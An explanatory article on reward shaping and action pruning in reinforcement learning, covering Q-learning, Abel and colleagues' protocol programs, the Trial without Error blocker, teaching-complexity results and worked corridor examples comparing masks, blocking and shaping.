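# Reward shaping and action pruning as human guidance in reinforcement learning

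## How a reinforcement learning agent learns and where a person can step in

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, and its surroundings (the environment) return a number, the reward. A learning rule then adjusts the agent's behaviour so that it receives more reward over time. The designer only has to score behaviour, not demonstrate the correct action. This makes the method widely usable, but it also makes learning slow, and some of the agent's mistakes can do real damage. A person who knows something about the task can help in two main ways. In reward shaping, the person adds a reward of their choosing to the task's own reward. In action pruning, the person stops the agent from taking certain actions in certain situations.

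Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate pruning with a small grid. The agent moves up, down, left or right. It receives a reward of +1 for reaching the goal, −200 for entering a lava pit and 0 for entering any other cell. Moving down from cell 34 leads safely to cell 33, but moving right from cell 33 leads into lava.

### The decision problem

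The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- a set of states (here the cells);
- a set of actions (the four moves);
- a transition function, which gives the probability that an action in one state leads to another;
- a reward function;
- a discount γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the present state and action alone determine the probabilities of what comes next, so the state has to contain everything from the past that still matters. In the grid, the cell number is enough. A car's state has to include its speed as well as its position, because what the brakes can do depends on the speed.

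A policy is a rule that assigns each action a probability in each state. The agent tries to find a policy with the highest expected return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is the discount factor. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2024), with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17. Many tasks are divided into episodes, which are separate attempts that run from a start state to an end state.

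The value V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Suppose γ is 0.9, lava ends the episode, and the shortest safe route from cell 33 reaches the goal on the third move. If the agent acts as well as possible after its first move, the first move of that route has a Q of 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. A safe move that adds two steps to the trip has a Q of 0.9⁴, about 0.66. Moving right has a Q of −200.

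An agent that always picks the best move therefore has V(33) = 0.81. If it moves right on one visit in a hundred and plays perfectly otherwise, V(33) falls to 0.99 × 0.81 − 0.01 × 200, or about −1.2.

### How the agent improves

With the transition and reward functions in hand, a computer could work out the best values backwards from the goal. Usually nobody has them, and the agent has to estimate values from experience. Q-learning does this with a table that holds one estimate for every pair of state and action. After each step from s to s′ with reward r, it makes the correction

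Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · (highest Q in s′) − Q(s, a) ]

where α is a step size between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5 and a table full of zeros, the first move right from cell 33 lowers that entry to −100 and the second lowers it to −150. The agent gets this information only by entering the lava. And since the table has a separate entry for every cell beside a pit, a fall from one cell leaves the entries for all the others at zero.

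Sarsa updates its estimates using the Q of the action the agent actually takes in the next state, where Q-learning uses the highest Q in that state. (The name stands for state, action, reward, state, action.) This makes Sarsa an on-policy method, meaning that it estimates the value of the policy the agent is following, including its exploratory actions and mistakes. Q-learning is off-policy because it estimates the value of the best policy while the agent follows a different, more exploratory one.

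Sutton and Barto (2018) show the practical consequences of this distinction in the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, with a walk along a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. One agent uses Q-learning and the other uses Sarsa, and both make a random move 10 per cent of the time. The Q-learning agent learns the optimal path, right along the edge, but keeps falling off because of its random moves. Sarsa takes the random moves into account, so its agent learns a longer path away from the edge. The Sarsa agent collects more reward during training, but the Q-learning agent's policy is better once the random moves stop.

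Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. A set of parameters θ gives each action a score in each state, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The method then moves θ a small step in the direction that raises the expected return. *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that for a small enough step along the exact gradient, the new policy is at least as good as the old one. In practice the agent estimates the gradient from its own recent attempts, which adds noise and makes the plain method on-policy. Softmax never outputs exactly zero, so some chance of entering the lava remains however low the score for "right" in cell 33 falls.

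When there are too many states to list in a table, as with camera images, the agent instead uses a function with adjustable parameters, today usually a neural network. In the simplest version, which *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) uses for Sarsa, a single list of weights determines the Q-values of all states and actions, so correcting the weights can change many values at once.

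This sharing can help a great deal. *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL* (2018) describes a chain of states in which one of two actions advances the agent and the other ends the episode. When the correct action is the same in every state, a network soon predicts "always take action 2" and suddenly solves the entire chain. If the correct action varies randomly from state to state, the network can't use this shortcut. Sharing can also hurt because new learning may overwrite old, which Sutton and Barto list among the field's open problems. So a teacher's advice about one state can affect what the agent learns about others, for better or worse.

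### Why experience is expensive

An agent has to explore, which means trying actions to learn what they are worth, including actions that currently look poor. The most common method is ε-greedy, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated Q. Another is to sample actions from a softmax over the estimates. Both methods work well when rewards arrive often. They do not work well in the lava grid, where rewards are rare, or "sparse". Until the agent has reached the goal once, nothing distinguishes one safe cell from another.

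Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, show how severe this problem can be with a "combination lock". At each of H steps, one action advances and the other ends the episode, and only the last step gives a reward. Random choices succeed once in about 2^H episodes, which is roughly a million for 20 steps and a billion for 30. The lock is contrived, but *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) compares a chain of this type with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game notorious for the same difficulty. Researchers still use locks as a test. *ReversedQ* (2026) uses two, with rewards of 0.25 and 1.0, so an agent that opens the lower-reward lock first may stop exploring.

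Reaching the goal once does not teach an agent the whole route. In a gridworld example from Sutton and Barto, the first successful episode changes only the value of the final move under one-step Sarsa, while a ten-step variant credits the last ten moves.

*Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) compares three grids to show how extra rewards can guide or mislead an agent's exploration. The goal is 13 moves away, and the episode leaves no time for a detour. When the only reward is at the goal, ε-greedy needs on the order of A^13 samples, where A is the number of actions, or about 67 million for four moves. In the second grid, small rewards lie along the shortest path, and the exponent shrinks from 13 to the distance between these rewards. In the third, the small rewards lead to the wrong corner. The agent follows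 them, gets stuck, and again needs exponentially many episodes to find the goal.

The exponential number of episodes comes from crude exploration and is not inherent in the task. Foster and Rakhlin prove that methods which deliberately favour poorly understood actions need only polynomially many episodes when states and actions are few enough to list. For large neural networks, however, Dann and colleagues reported in 2022 that nobody knew how to run methods with comparable guarantees using a reasonable amount of computation, and practitioners kept using ε-greedy. A fair test of human advice therefore sometimes compares it with a better exploration method as well as with an unaided beginner.

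### Speed and safety are different measurements

Sample efficiency is how little experience an agent needs to reach a given level of performance. Regret is the total reward lost during learning compared with acting optimally from the start. It is the sum, over all episodes, of the difference between the best policy's expected return and that of the agent's current policy. Two agents can have the same sample efficiency but different regret. Suppose both start every episode in cell 33, where the best return is 0.81, and both learn to act optimally after 1,000 episodes. The first earns nothing until then, so its realised loss is 810. The second does the same except that it steps straight into the lava in 50 of those episodes, which raises its realised loss to 10,810.

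Even with regret as the measure, enough good behaviour can offset a fall. At these numbers, one fall counts as much as 248 wasted episodes. No such trade-off is acceptable for a robot that might injure someone, so Abel and colleagues let the agent take merely sub-optimal actions while it learns but never catastrophic ones, even early on.

Safety during training is also different from the safety of the finished policy. The Q-learner on the cliff falls many times in training but learns a policy that, when followed exactly, never leads to a fall. Conversely, an agent that a guard kept out of the lava throughout training may never have learned to avoid it, and may walk in once the guard is removed. Falls in training do little harm in a simulator, which is where most applications learned their policies as of 2018, according to Sutton and Barto. But they add that simulators often cannot reproduce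 the real world closely enough, especially when the outcome depends on how people behave. If an agent learns in the real world instead, its training mistakes happen there too.

### Where a person can step in

The agent and its environment exchange states, actions and rewards, and a person can alter any of these. Hiding confusing detail or training in simulation, for example, alters the states. Reward shaping alters the rewards, and action pruning restricts which actions the agent can take.

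In the lava grid, a teacher using reward shaping might give the agent a small bonus for each move towards the goal, so that it has something to learn from long before its first success. Sutton and Barto are wary of such bonuses because a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them even if that means losing the game. They prefer to put prior knowledge into the agent's initial policy or value estimates and use the reward only to define the goal. However, Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that one form of extra reward leaves the best policies unchanged.

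Pruning can happen inside or outside the agent. A mask inside the agent sets the probability of "right" in cell 33 to zero before the agent chooses. Designers often do this without naming it. Sutton and Barto, for example, describe a can-collecting robot whose list of actions omits recharging when the battery is high, because recharging then would always be foolish. With blocking, the agent chooses "right", but a person or a program outside the agent intercepts the choice, and the agent stays in cell 33.

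A penalty is a negative reward for the forbidden move. A penalty alone doesn't prevent the move, since the agent has to make it before it can learn from the penalty. Abel and colleagues combine the penalty with blocking. When their agent tries the forbidden move, it stays in cell 33 and receives a reward of −200 or lower, as if it had fallen, with no sign that a human intervened.

Anyone choosing among these methods needs to know how much experience each one saves and how safe each leaves the agent, both during and after training. A more theoretical question is whether shaping and pruning are really the same method. Abel and colleagues present both as special cases of a "protocol program", which sits between the agent and the environment and edits the signals passing between them. Evidence about one method should carry over to the other if they share more than notation, but otherwise each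 needs its own evidence.

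## Writing both kinds of guidance as a program between agent and environment

Most methods for advising an agent are designed for one type of learner. A method that edits Q-values suits an agent that keeps a table of them, but a policy gradient agent may have none. Abel and colleagues wanted "agent-agnostic" guidance, which works with any learner, so they let the teacher act only on the signals that pass between the agent and its environment. They describe all such guidance with three functions.

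The agent is a function L: S × R → A that takes the state the agent has just reached and the reward for its previous action, and returns its next action. L can have memory and choose at random, so the definition covers both a Q-learner with its table and a neural network in the middle of training.

The human is a function H with no fixed input or output type. For example, H might receive the whole history so far and the agent's proposed action, and return either that action or a different one. Abel and colleagues assume that the person knows roughly how their answers are used and tries to help in good faith. Live supervision is laborious and slows training, so in their experiments a program written in advance serves as H.

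The protocol program P connects the two. It takes a state and a reward and returns an action, as L does, so it can take the agent's place. Before it returns an action, P can call L and H any number of times and change what each receives. The aim is for P to collect more reward from the environment than L would alone. Rewards that P makes up steer the agent's learning but do not count towards this total.

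### The programs

The plainest program returns L(s, r) and leaves the agent in control. If it returns H(s, r) instead, the person does the task and the agent gets no experience at all. Manipulating the reward takes one more line:

```
ManipulateReward(s, r):
    r_new = H(s, r)
    return L(s, r_new)
```

Remark 1 in the paper states that for any reward shaping function, there is a program that produces the same rewards. Abel and colleagues prove this by having H add the extra reward to r. In potential-based shaping, the extra reward is γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state). The agent has already reached the next state by the time the program runs, so H has to store the state the agent came from, which the definition permits because H can have a memory.

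The remark also covers potentials that depend on the action or change over time. It covers a limited form of setting the agent's initial Q-values too, since potential-based shaping has the same effect for Q-learners under some assumptions. H can also replace the task's reward r with its own, as in TAMER, a system by Knox and Stone in which a person watches the agent and scores what it does.

Pruning needs a loop:

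```
PruneActions(s, r):
    a = L(s, r)
    while a is forbidden in s:
        r_new = H(s, a)
        a = L(s, r_new)
    return a
```

This loop both blocks and penalizes moves, as in the lava grid. When the agent in cell 33 proposes to move right, the program sends nothing to the environment and calls L again with state 33 and a reward of −200. L updates itself and proposes another move, and this repeats until it proposes a permitted one. The agent thus experiences at least two moves for the one that reaches the environment.

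Remark 2 is that for any set of state-action pairs, some program ensures that the agent never executes those actions in those states. The loop above proves this, because it cannot return a forbidden action. But it can run forever if the agent learns nothing from the penalty and keeps proposing the same action. The loop also assumes that the state stays the same until the agent proposes an allowed action. This is true in a grid, but a car keeps rolling when it receives no new command, so telling its agent that it is still in the same state would be false.

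Abel and colleagues sort protocol programs into seven families, according to whether the human alters states, actions, rewards or some combination of these. They classify pruning as altering only actions, but their pruning program alters all three: it blocks the action, reports the old state as the result of the blocked move, and sends an invented reward of −200. If the program sent 0 instead, the blocked move would have a Q of 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73, since the agent could still take the best route one step later. That is higher than the 0.66 of a safe move that adds two steps to the trip, so the agent would come to prefer trying to walk into the lava over a harmless detour. Pruning and shaping look alike in this schema partly because this version of pruning already includes a reward chosen by the teacher.

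Training in simulation shows how far a program can go:

```
TrainInSimulation(s, r):
    s_sim, r_sim = s, r
    while H(history) is not "agent is ready":
        a = L(s_sim, r_sim)
        add (s_sim, r_sim, a) to history
        r_sim, s_sim = simulator's response to a
    return L(s, r)
```

The simulator is inside P, so the agent may take a million simulated steps during the first call, before it takes any action in the real environment. The person watches the history and decides when to move the agent to the real environment. A program can also make smaller changes to states, by replacing the full description of a state with a few features that matter, or by hiding confusing ones until the agent has learned the basics.

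### Why a mask falls outside

In a softmax policy, a mask sets the score of "right" in cell 33 to minus infinity before the scores become probabilities. A protocol program cannot do this, because it receives only the action the agent has already chosen. *Constraint-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the same distinction. A designer can constrain the agent's observations, rewards or actions while treating it as a black box, but constraining its internal mechanisms requires access to them.

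A program cannot imitate a mask by calling L repeatedly until it returns a permitted action, because L counts every call as a step and learns from the state and reward it receives. Suppose the policy has probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the first action is forbidden. Drawing from this policy until a permitted action came up would give the other two actions probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27, the same as a mask. But each extra call would add an event to the agent's experience that the environment never produced, whereas a mask leaves no trace of the forbidden action. The program could instead include a list of permitted actions in the state, but that helps only if the agent's designer has written code to read the list, and then the guidance is no longer agent-agnostic.

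Abel and colleagues acknowledge other limitations of their schema. It excludes any method that relies on knowing the agent's learning algorithm, its representation of the task, its prior beliefs or its settings. The agent cannot ask the teacher an informative question, since L returns only actions. The teacher cannot pick the most useful advice, because that depends on what the agent already knows and how it explores. The agent has no model of how people produce advice, so it cannot allow for a teacher who is sometimes wrong.

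This last exclusion rules out a method by Griffith and colleagues, described in *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020), that treats a person's feedback as evidence about which action is best. The method turns the feedback into a probability for each action and multiplies these by the agent's own probabilities. If the agent gives left 0.7 and right 0.3, and the feedback gives left 0.2 and right 0.8, the combined policy picks right about 63 per cent of the time. The method beat reward shaping and two other ways of using the same kind of feedback, but it needs the agent's probabilities, which no protocol program can access.

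### What fitting the schema tells a designer

Shaping and pruning are both special cases of one schema mostly because the schema requires so little. P can be any function, with or without memory, that turns states and rewards into actions, even one that ignores both the agent and the human. Remark 1 applies to a program that rewards the agent for walking in circles as well as to a helpful one, and Remark 2 holds even if the list of forbidden moves includes the only route to the goal. A method that fits the schema needs no access to the inside of the agent, but the fit doesn't establish whether the method saves experience, or for which learners.

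The two remarks also guarantee different things. Remark 2 concerns what reaches the environment, so it holds for any agent. Neither an untrained agent nor one that has learned to seek out lava can get past the loop. Remark 1 concerns what reaches the agent, so the effect of the guidance depends on the agent. For example, L can be a function that ignores its reward input, in which case no shaping reward will keep the agent out of the lava. This difference matters more than the shared notation when choosing between the methods, because a program can enforce a limit on actions without knowing anything about the learner, but cannot guarantee faster learning without that knowledge.

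Abel and colleagues argue for generality because researchers facing a hard problem try many algorithms with different structures, and rebuilding an advice method for each takes substantial effort. A method built for one algorithm may work well with it but poorly with others. A fixed boundary between advice and learner also keeps the design manageable as both become more complicated. Abel and colleagues expect a common notation to reveal untried combinations, such as simplifying states while also pruning actions, and they hope it will clarify how much a teacher needs to know to be useful. Their third remark begins to address this question by deriving a pruning rule from a teacher's approximate knowledge of action values.

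The argument from modularity is the strongest of these, and later work supports it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) built directly on protocol programs, and two of its four authors had worked on the earlier paper. It changed the pruning step so that the overseer replaces a forbidden action with a safe one and penalizes the agent. The environment then moves on as normal, so it no longer has to wait. The researchers also trained a neural network, the Blocker, to take over the person's blocking decisions.

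In the Atari game Pong, the Blocker was trained on data from one agent and then attached to others. Some had different network designs, one used a version of deep Q-learning instead of the original policy gradient method, and one had learned in a modified game to seek out the forbidden zone. The Blocker stopped every catastrophe in all these cases, and the agents still mastered the game. Such reuse would be hard if the advice were built into a particular learner.

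Pong's forbidden zone is the bottom of the screen, which is easy to recognise from any agent's play, but in Road Runner, a more complex game, an agent found situations in which the Blocker failed. A hand-written rule about lava applies equally to every agent. A program with a learned rule can also be connected to any agent, but the rule may misjudge actions in situations its training data did not cover, and a new agent may reach such situations.

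The formal schema has had less influence outside this line of work. A survey, *Towards Sample-Efficiency and Generalization of Transfer and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites the paper as an example of a teacher-student framework in which the teacher is typically human. However, the definition of H does not require a person, and some newer systems don't use one. In *Accelerating Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Agent Guidance* (2026), a software agent supervises a robot as it learns. When the agent detects a failure, it computes a corrective movement for the robot to follow. It also defines a three-dimensional box around the relevant part of the workspace and rules out actions that would take the robot outside it. Both interventions resemble those described by Abel and colleagues, although the second fits their schema only if the check happens outside the learner.

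### Schemes that assume more and predict more

Zhang, Bharti and colleagues (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning*, start from almost the same picture. At each step their teacher may be able to replace the state, the agent's action or the reward. But they fix the learner as a Q-learner with a table, and this lets them calculate how many steps a teacher needs to instil a chosen policy in the worst case. The answer depends on what the teacher can change. For a task with n states and m actions:

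| What the teacher can change | Steps needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| States, rewards and the agent's actions | n |
| States and rewards | n(m − 1) |
| Rewards, and which of the possible next states occurs | on the order of n·m·T·(1/(1 − ε))^D |
| Rewards only | on the order of n·m·T·(1/((1 − ε)p))^D |

Here T is the length of an episode, ε is the probability that the agent departs from its currently preferred action, D is the number of moves to the state that is hardest to reach, and p is the smallest probability of any possible transition.

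In a grid of 25 cells with four moves, a teacher who controls everything needs 25 steps, one for each cell. In each step, the teacher makes the agent take the right action and gives a reward large enough for the agent to rank that action first. A teacher who can't control actions needs 75 steps if the agent ranks the right action last in every cell, because the agent has to try the three other actions first and the teacher has to punish each one.

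The last two rows grow much faster because the teacher can no longer place the agent directly in any state. It has to use rewards to lead the agent to each state, and one stray move can stop the agent from getting there. With ε = 0.1 and the farthest state 13 moves away, the factor raised to the power D is about 4 if the teacher can choose among the possible next states. It is about 32,000 if the teacher can change only rewards and some transitions have a probability of one half.

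So the value of being able to override actions can be calculated here, which is not possible with protocol programs. The calculation requires that the teacher read the agent's Q-table at every step and know its update rule. The results assume that each update changes a single entry in the table, so they do not carry over to neural networks. They also cover only the number of steps until the agent has the right policy, not any harm along the way.

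In some work from economics and computer science, the teacher has even less power. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) considers an interested party who can attach rewards to states but cannot impose actions, like a firm offering discounts to a customer. The rewards must stay within a budget and cannot be negative, so a −200 for touching lava would not be allowed. The interested party also has different goals from the agent, and its incentives are meant to change the agent's best policy, whereas potential-based shaping is designed to leave that policy unchanged.

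Zhang and Parkes prove that finding the best incentives is NP-hard, even when the interested party knows the agent's rewards exactly. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has a fast general method. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. The agent dislikes carrying each item in proportion to its weight, the interested party offers it incentives to carry the item anyway, and the budget for incentives corresponds to the weight limit. Computing an ideal set of bonuses may therefore be impractical, but the difficulty comes from the budget and the conflict of interest, and a teacher who shares the agent's goal may face neither.

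In *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, Zhang, Chen and Parkes extend the idea to any limited change in an agent's surroundings, such as a change to a website's layout. The designer makes a change, observes the agent's response and discards every hypothesis about the agent's preferences that does not fit. If there are 50 hypotheses and the value of possible outcomes to the designer spans 100 points, the method comes within one point of the best achievable result in at most 57 rounds. This guarantee requires the designer to know the rule by which the agent turns preferences into decisions, and requires that rule to stay fixed. The second condition fails for a reinforcement learning agent in training, because every update changes the rule.

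Guidance can also carry information about what the teacher wants. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every piece of human feedback as a choice from a set of options, each standing for some robot behaviour. They assume the person chooses an option with probability proportional to exp(β × reward), so options with higher reward are more likely to be chosen, and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. For example, a person who switches a robot off chooses to stop it where it is rather than let it carry on.

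Suppose β is 1, stopping is worth 0, and the robot considers it equally likely that its plan is worth +2 or −2 to the person. The person would switch the robot off 12 per cent of the time if the plan is worth +2 and 88 per cent of the time if it is worth −2. If the robot is switched off, it should therefore be 88 per cent confident that its plan was bad. In a protocol program, the agent learns from the same intervention only whatever penalty the programmer attached to it.

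This scheme gives testable rules for combining different kinds of feedback, by multiplying their probabilities, and for choosing which kind to ask for next. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tried, demonstrations were the most informative feedback to request early on, and comparisons between two behaviours were better later. But the scheme is far from agent-agnostic, because the robot has to reason about rewards in this way. A wrong model of the person can also leave the robot with a worse reward function than one written by hand. Jeon and colleagues accept that some kinds of feedback will not fit the scheme.

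Najar and Chetouani classify human advice by the stage of learning at which it enters: the reward, the value estimates, the policy or the final decision. Advice that limits the agent to a few actions belongs to the last stage, because it changes what the agent does without changing its internal variables. Protocol programs cover advice that enters at the reward or the final decision, but not most advice that enters at the value estimates or the policy.

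Performance also differs by stage. Knox and Stone compared several ways of using a person's ratings and found that methods did better the more directly they affected the choice of action, and worse the more they altered the updates to Q-values. Najar and Chetouani suggest this is because a Q-value reflects the distance to the goal, through discounting, while a person's approval of a move usually concerns that move alone. The comparison tested ratings rather than lists of forbidden actions, so it supports pruning only by analogy.

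Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews methods whose guidance changes during training and classifies them by what they do to the task's reward. Some methods add to it. Others replace it entirely, for instance with a model of human preferences. A third class redistributes it, for instance by spreading a final score over the steps that led to it. The rest leave the reward unchanged and act elsewhere, such as on action selection. Bahrpeyma devised these classes for the review, but they separate cases that the protocol schema merges. The ManipulateReward program above is the same whether H adds to r or discards it, yet the theorems on policy invariance apply directly only to methods that add to the reward.

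Spreading a final score back over earlier steps does not fit that program, because P returns each reward at its step and cannot revise it once the outcome is known. Pruning also takes two forms. A mask leaves the reward unchanged and belongs with guidance outside the reward, while the pruning program of Abel and colleagues also replaces the reward for every move it blocks.

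## The same corridor with four kinds of guidance

If a task is small enough, we can work out by hand how much experience each kind of guidance saves. Suppose an agent starts in cell 0 of a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 100. Reaching the exit in cell 100 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other move gives 0. The agent can go left or right, and going left in cell 0 leaves it where it is.

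The agent uses Q-learning with a Q-table that starts at zero, a step size α of 0.5 and no discounting (γ = 1). It greedily takes the action with the higher Q, or picks either with equal probability if they tie. We measure the expected number of choices it makes before it first reaches the exit. A choice counts even if a wall or an overseer stops the move.

### Choices before the first exit

**No guidance.** Every reward before the exit is 0, so every Q stays at 0 and the agent tosses a coin in every cell. Whitehead (1991), in *A Complexity Analysis of Cooperative Mechanisms in Reinforcement Learning*, treats the first search of such a learner as a random walk. Let h(k) be the expected number of choices needed to get from cell k to cell k + 1. In cell 0 the agent goes right half the time, so h(0) = 2. In a later cell it makes one choice, and half the time it lands in cell k − 1, has to get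 back to cell k, and starts again:

h(k) = 1 + ½ [h(k − 1) + h(k)], so h(k) = h(k − 1) + 2

The first step therefore takes 2 choices, the second 4, the third 6, and so on up to 200 for the last. For a corridor of n steps, the total is n(n + 1), which is 10,100 here.

**Mask.** With "left" masked, the agent has one action per cell and gets out in 100 choices.

**Blocking with a penalty of −1.** In each new cell, Q(left) and Q(right) are tied at 0, so the agent chooses at random. Half the time it picks right and moves on. Otherwise it picks left, is blocked, and Q(left) becomes 0.5 × (−1 + 0) = −0.5, where the 0 is the highest Q in the cell. Q(right) is still 0, so the agent picks right next. Each cell takes 1.5 choices on average, and the whole corridor takes 150. Any negative penalty gives the same result. With a penalty of 0, the tie would remain and the agent would need 200 choices on average.

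**Potential-based shaping.** Let Φ be minus the distance to the exit, which is −100 in cell 0 and 0 at the exit. A step right then earns an extra +1, a step left earns −1, and bumping into the wall in cell 0 earns nothing. The agent again chooses at random in each new cell. If it goes right, Q(right) rises to 0.5 and it moves on. If it goes left, it lands in a cell where Q(right) is already 0.5, so Q(left) in the cell it came from becomes 0.5 × (−1 + 0.5) = −0.25. It then steps right to return to that cell and right again to move on. The mistake adds two choices, so each cell takes 2 choices on average. Cell 0 also takes 2 on average, because a bump leaves the tie in place. The average total is 200 choices.

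The gap between 150 and 200 comes from where the agent is when it receives the correction. Whitehead noticed the same problem with an outside critic who rewards or punishes each move. By the time the learner receives the feedback, it is in a neighbouring state where the feedback is of no use. He proved that if the learner can undo its bad moves, its search time depends on the length of the best route and not on the number of states. Blocking a bad move keeps the agent in its cell, so it doesn't have to go back.

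### How much the figures depend on the set-up

The corridor is relatively easy for an unguided agent because a random choice is as likely to help as to hurt. Whitehead showed that search time grows exponentially with the size of the task when random choices lead away from the goal more often than towards it. If each cell instead offers 20 actions, 11 leading left and 9 leading right, the same recursion gives about 29 billion choices without guidance. With the mask, the agent still needs 100 choices. It needs about 210 with blocking and about 319 with shaping.

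A better-designed learner would narrow the gap by doing better without guidance. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Exploration with and without a Map*, gave Q-learning a reward of −1 for every action, which makes untried actions look better than tried ones. With n states and predictable moves, their agent needs at most on the order of n³ steps to find a goal, however the states are connected. The 10,100 figure is therefore for a learner with no step penalty and no other reason to explore.

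The shaping figure is the most fragile. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that shaping has the same effect as starting the Q-table at Φ. Here that means filling in −100 for cell 0, −99 for cell 1 and so on, with no extra rewards. He also warned that starting values below the true ones can make the search for a goal exponentially long.

The corridor avoids this only because γ is 1. With γ = 0.99, a bump against the wall in cell 0 earns 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = +1. An agent whose first choice is left therefore raises Q(left) above Q(right) and keeps bumping into the wall forever. This happens in half of all runs, even though the potential is correct in every cell. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2006), in *Reward function and initial values*, call this kind of behaviour "moving round in circles", and left it out of their maze experiments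 because the agent took too long to reach the goal.

### Steps to the left, and what the agent has learned

In this corridor a step to the left only wastes time. If each one damaged a robot, the ranking would look different:

| Guidance | Choices before first exit | Times agent chose left | Steps actually taken left | Choices to next exit if guidance stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,100 | 5,050 | 4,950 | 9,901 |
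| Mask | 100 | 0 | 0 | 9,901 |
| Blocking with penalty | 150 | 50 | 0 | 295 |
| Shaping | 200 | 50.5 | 49.5 | 100 |

All figures are averages. Shaping is only a little slower than blocking, but it allows about 50 harmful steps, while blocking allows none. Compared with no guidance, shaping cuts the harm a hundredfold, simply because the agent spends less time wandering. That reduction would be a good result if each harmful step caused only a scratch, but useless if a single one were catastrophic.

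The last column reverses the order of the three methods. The masked agent exited once, which raised only Q(right) in cell 99, so without the mask it wanders almost as long as an untrained agent. The blocked agent has a negative Q for left in about half the cells. The shaped agent has a positive Q for right in every cell and walks straight out.

If the guidance stays in place, blocking loses most of its speed advantage over shaping. The shaped agent makes about 100 extra choices, all in the first episode. The blocked agent makes 50 in the first episode and then keeps trying left in cells where the tie remains, because the reward at the exit spreads back by only one cell per episode. It makes about 99 in total.

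### The exit at the other end

Now suppose the teacher gives the same advice as before, but the advice is wrong. The exit is in cell 0, the agent starts in cell 50, and going right in cell 100 leaves the agent where it is. An unguided agent would get out after 7,550 choices on average.

With the mask, the agent walks to cell 100 and never leaves. More exploration can't help, because the mask applies to random choices too. Blocking has the same result.

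With shaping, the exit is still reachable and is still the best place to go. The second point follows from the theorem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which holds for any potential, and it can be checked by adding up the rewards in the corridor. Walking right and staying there earns 50 in extra reward. Walking left loses 49 over the first 49 steps, then earns 99 on the last step plus the reward of 1 for the exit, for a total of 51. The margin is 1, the same as without shaping.

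The 99 arises because a state that ends the episode must have zero potential, a condition Müller and Kudenko (2025) stress in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. If the teacher leaves Φ at −100 in cell 0, the walk to the exit totals −49 and the best policy is to stay at the wrong end.

The greedy agent is very unlikely to find the best policy. The first time it goes right in any cell, it gets a bonus and always goes right in that cell afterward. To reach the exit, it has to pick left on its first visit to each of 50 cells in a row, which has a probability of about one in 10¹⁵. Otherwise it ends up in cell 100, like the masked agent.

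Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best policy eventually only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. If 10 per cent of its choices are random, it steps left only about one time in twenty in the cells it has visited. It therefore drifts back to the wrong end, and the search takes far longer than the 7,550 needed without guidance.

Experiments support both parts of this. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, tested a "bad expert" who rewarded every move away from the goal. Two methods that preserve the best policy still found it. An earlier method did not, and they showed that its published guarantee was false. But their grid had only four cells, so a few random moves were enough to reach the goal.

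Müller and Kudenko used a larger grid and gave the agent a potential that guided it perfectly to the goal. When they shifted the potential by a constant that did not suit the table's starting values, the agent failed to improve within 250,000 steps. Even with correct advice, an agent that recovers in the limit can take a very long time to do so.

Mistaken masks are usually milder than the one in the corridor, and they limit how well the agent can perform. In *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025) trained agents to order stock, using two masks that tied orders to a standard rule of thumb. The rule is not optimal when lost sales are cheap, and in that case, with random delivery times, the masks raised average costs from 3.3 to 3.6 and 3.8. When lost sales cost four times as much, the same masks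 lowered costs from 8.3 to 7.9 and 8.1. An agent trained under a mask cannot learn whether the mask raises or lowers its costs, because it never observes what the excluded orders would have cost.

A wrong mask is at least easy to undo. It doesn't change the Q-table, so once someone removes it, the agent wanders from cell 100 to the exit in 10,100 choices on average. A penalty or a misleading potential leaves a negative Q-value for moving left in cell 100. The greedy agent stays there even after the guidance stops, so the teacher also has to reset the table or make the agent explore.

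### What the corridor leaves out

Moves in the corridor always go in the chosen direction. If one move in ten went the opposite way, the masked agent would need about 125 choices and would step left about 12 times, because a mask controls which action the agent chooses, not where that action takes it. Under shaping, if the agent's first attempt to go right took it left, Q(right) would fall below zero and the agent would wrongly try left on its next visit.

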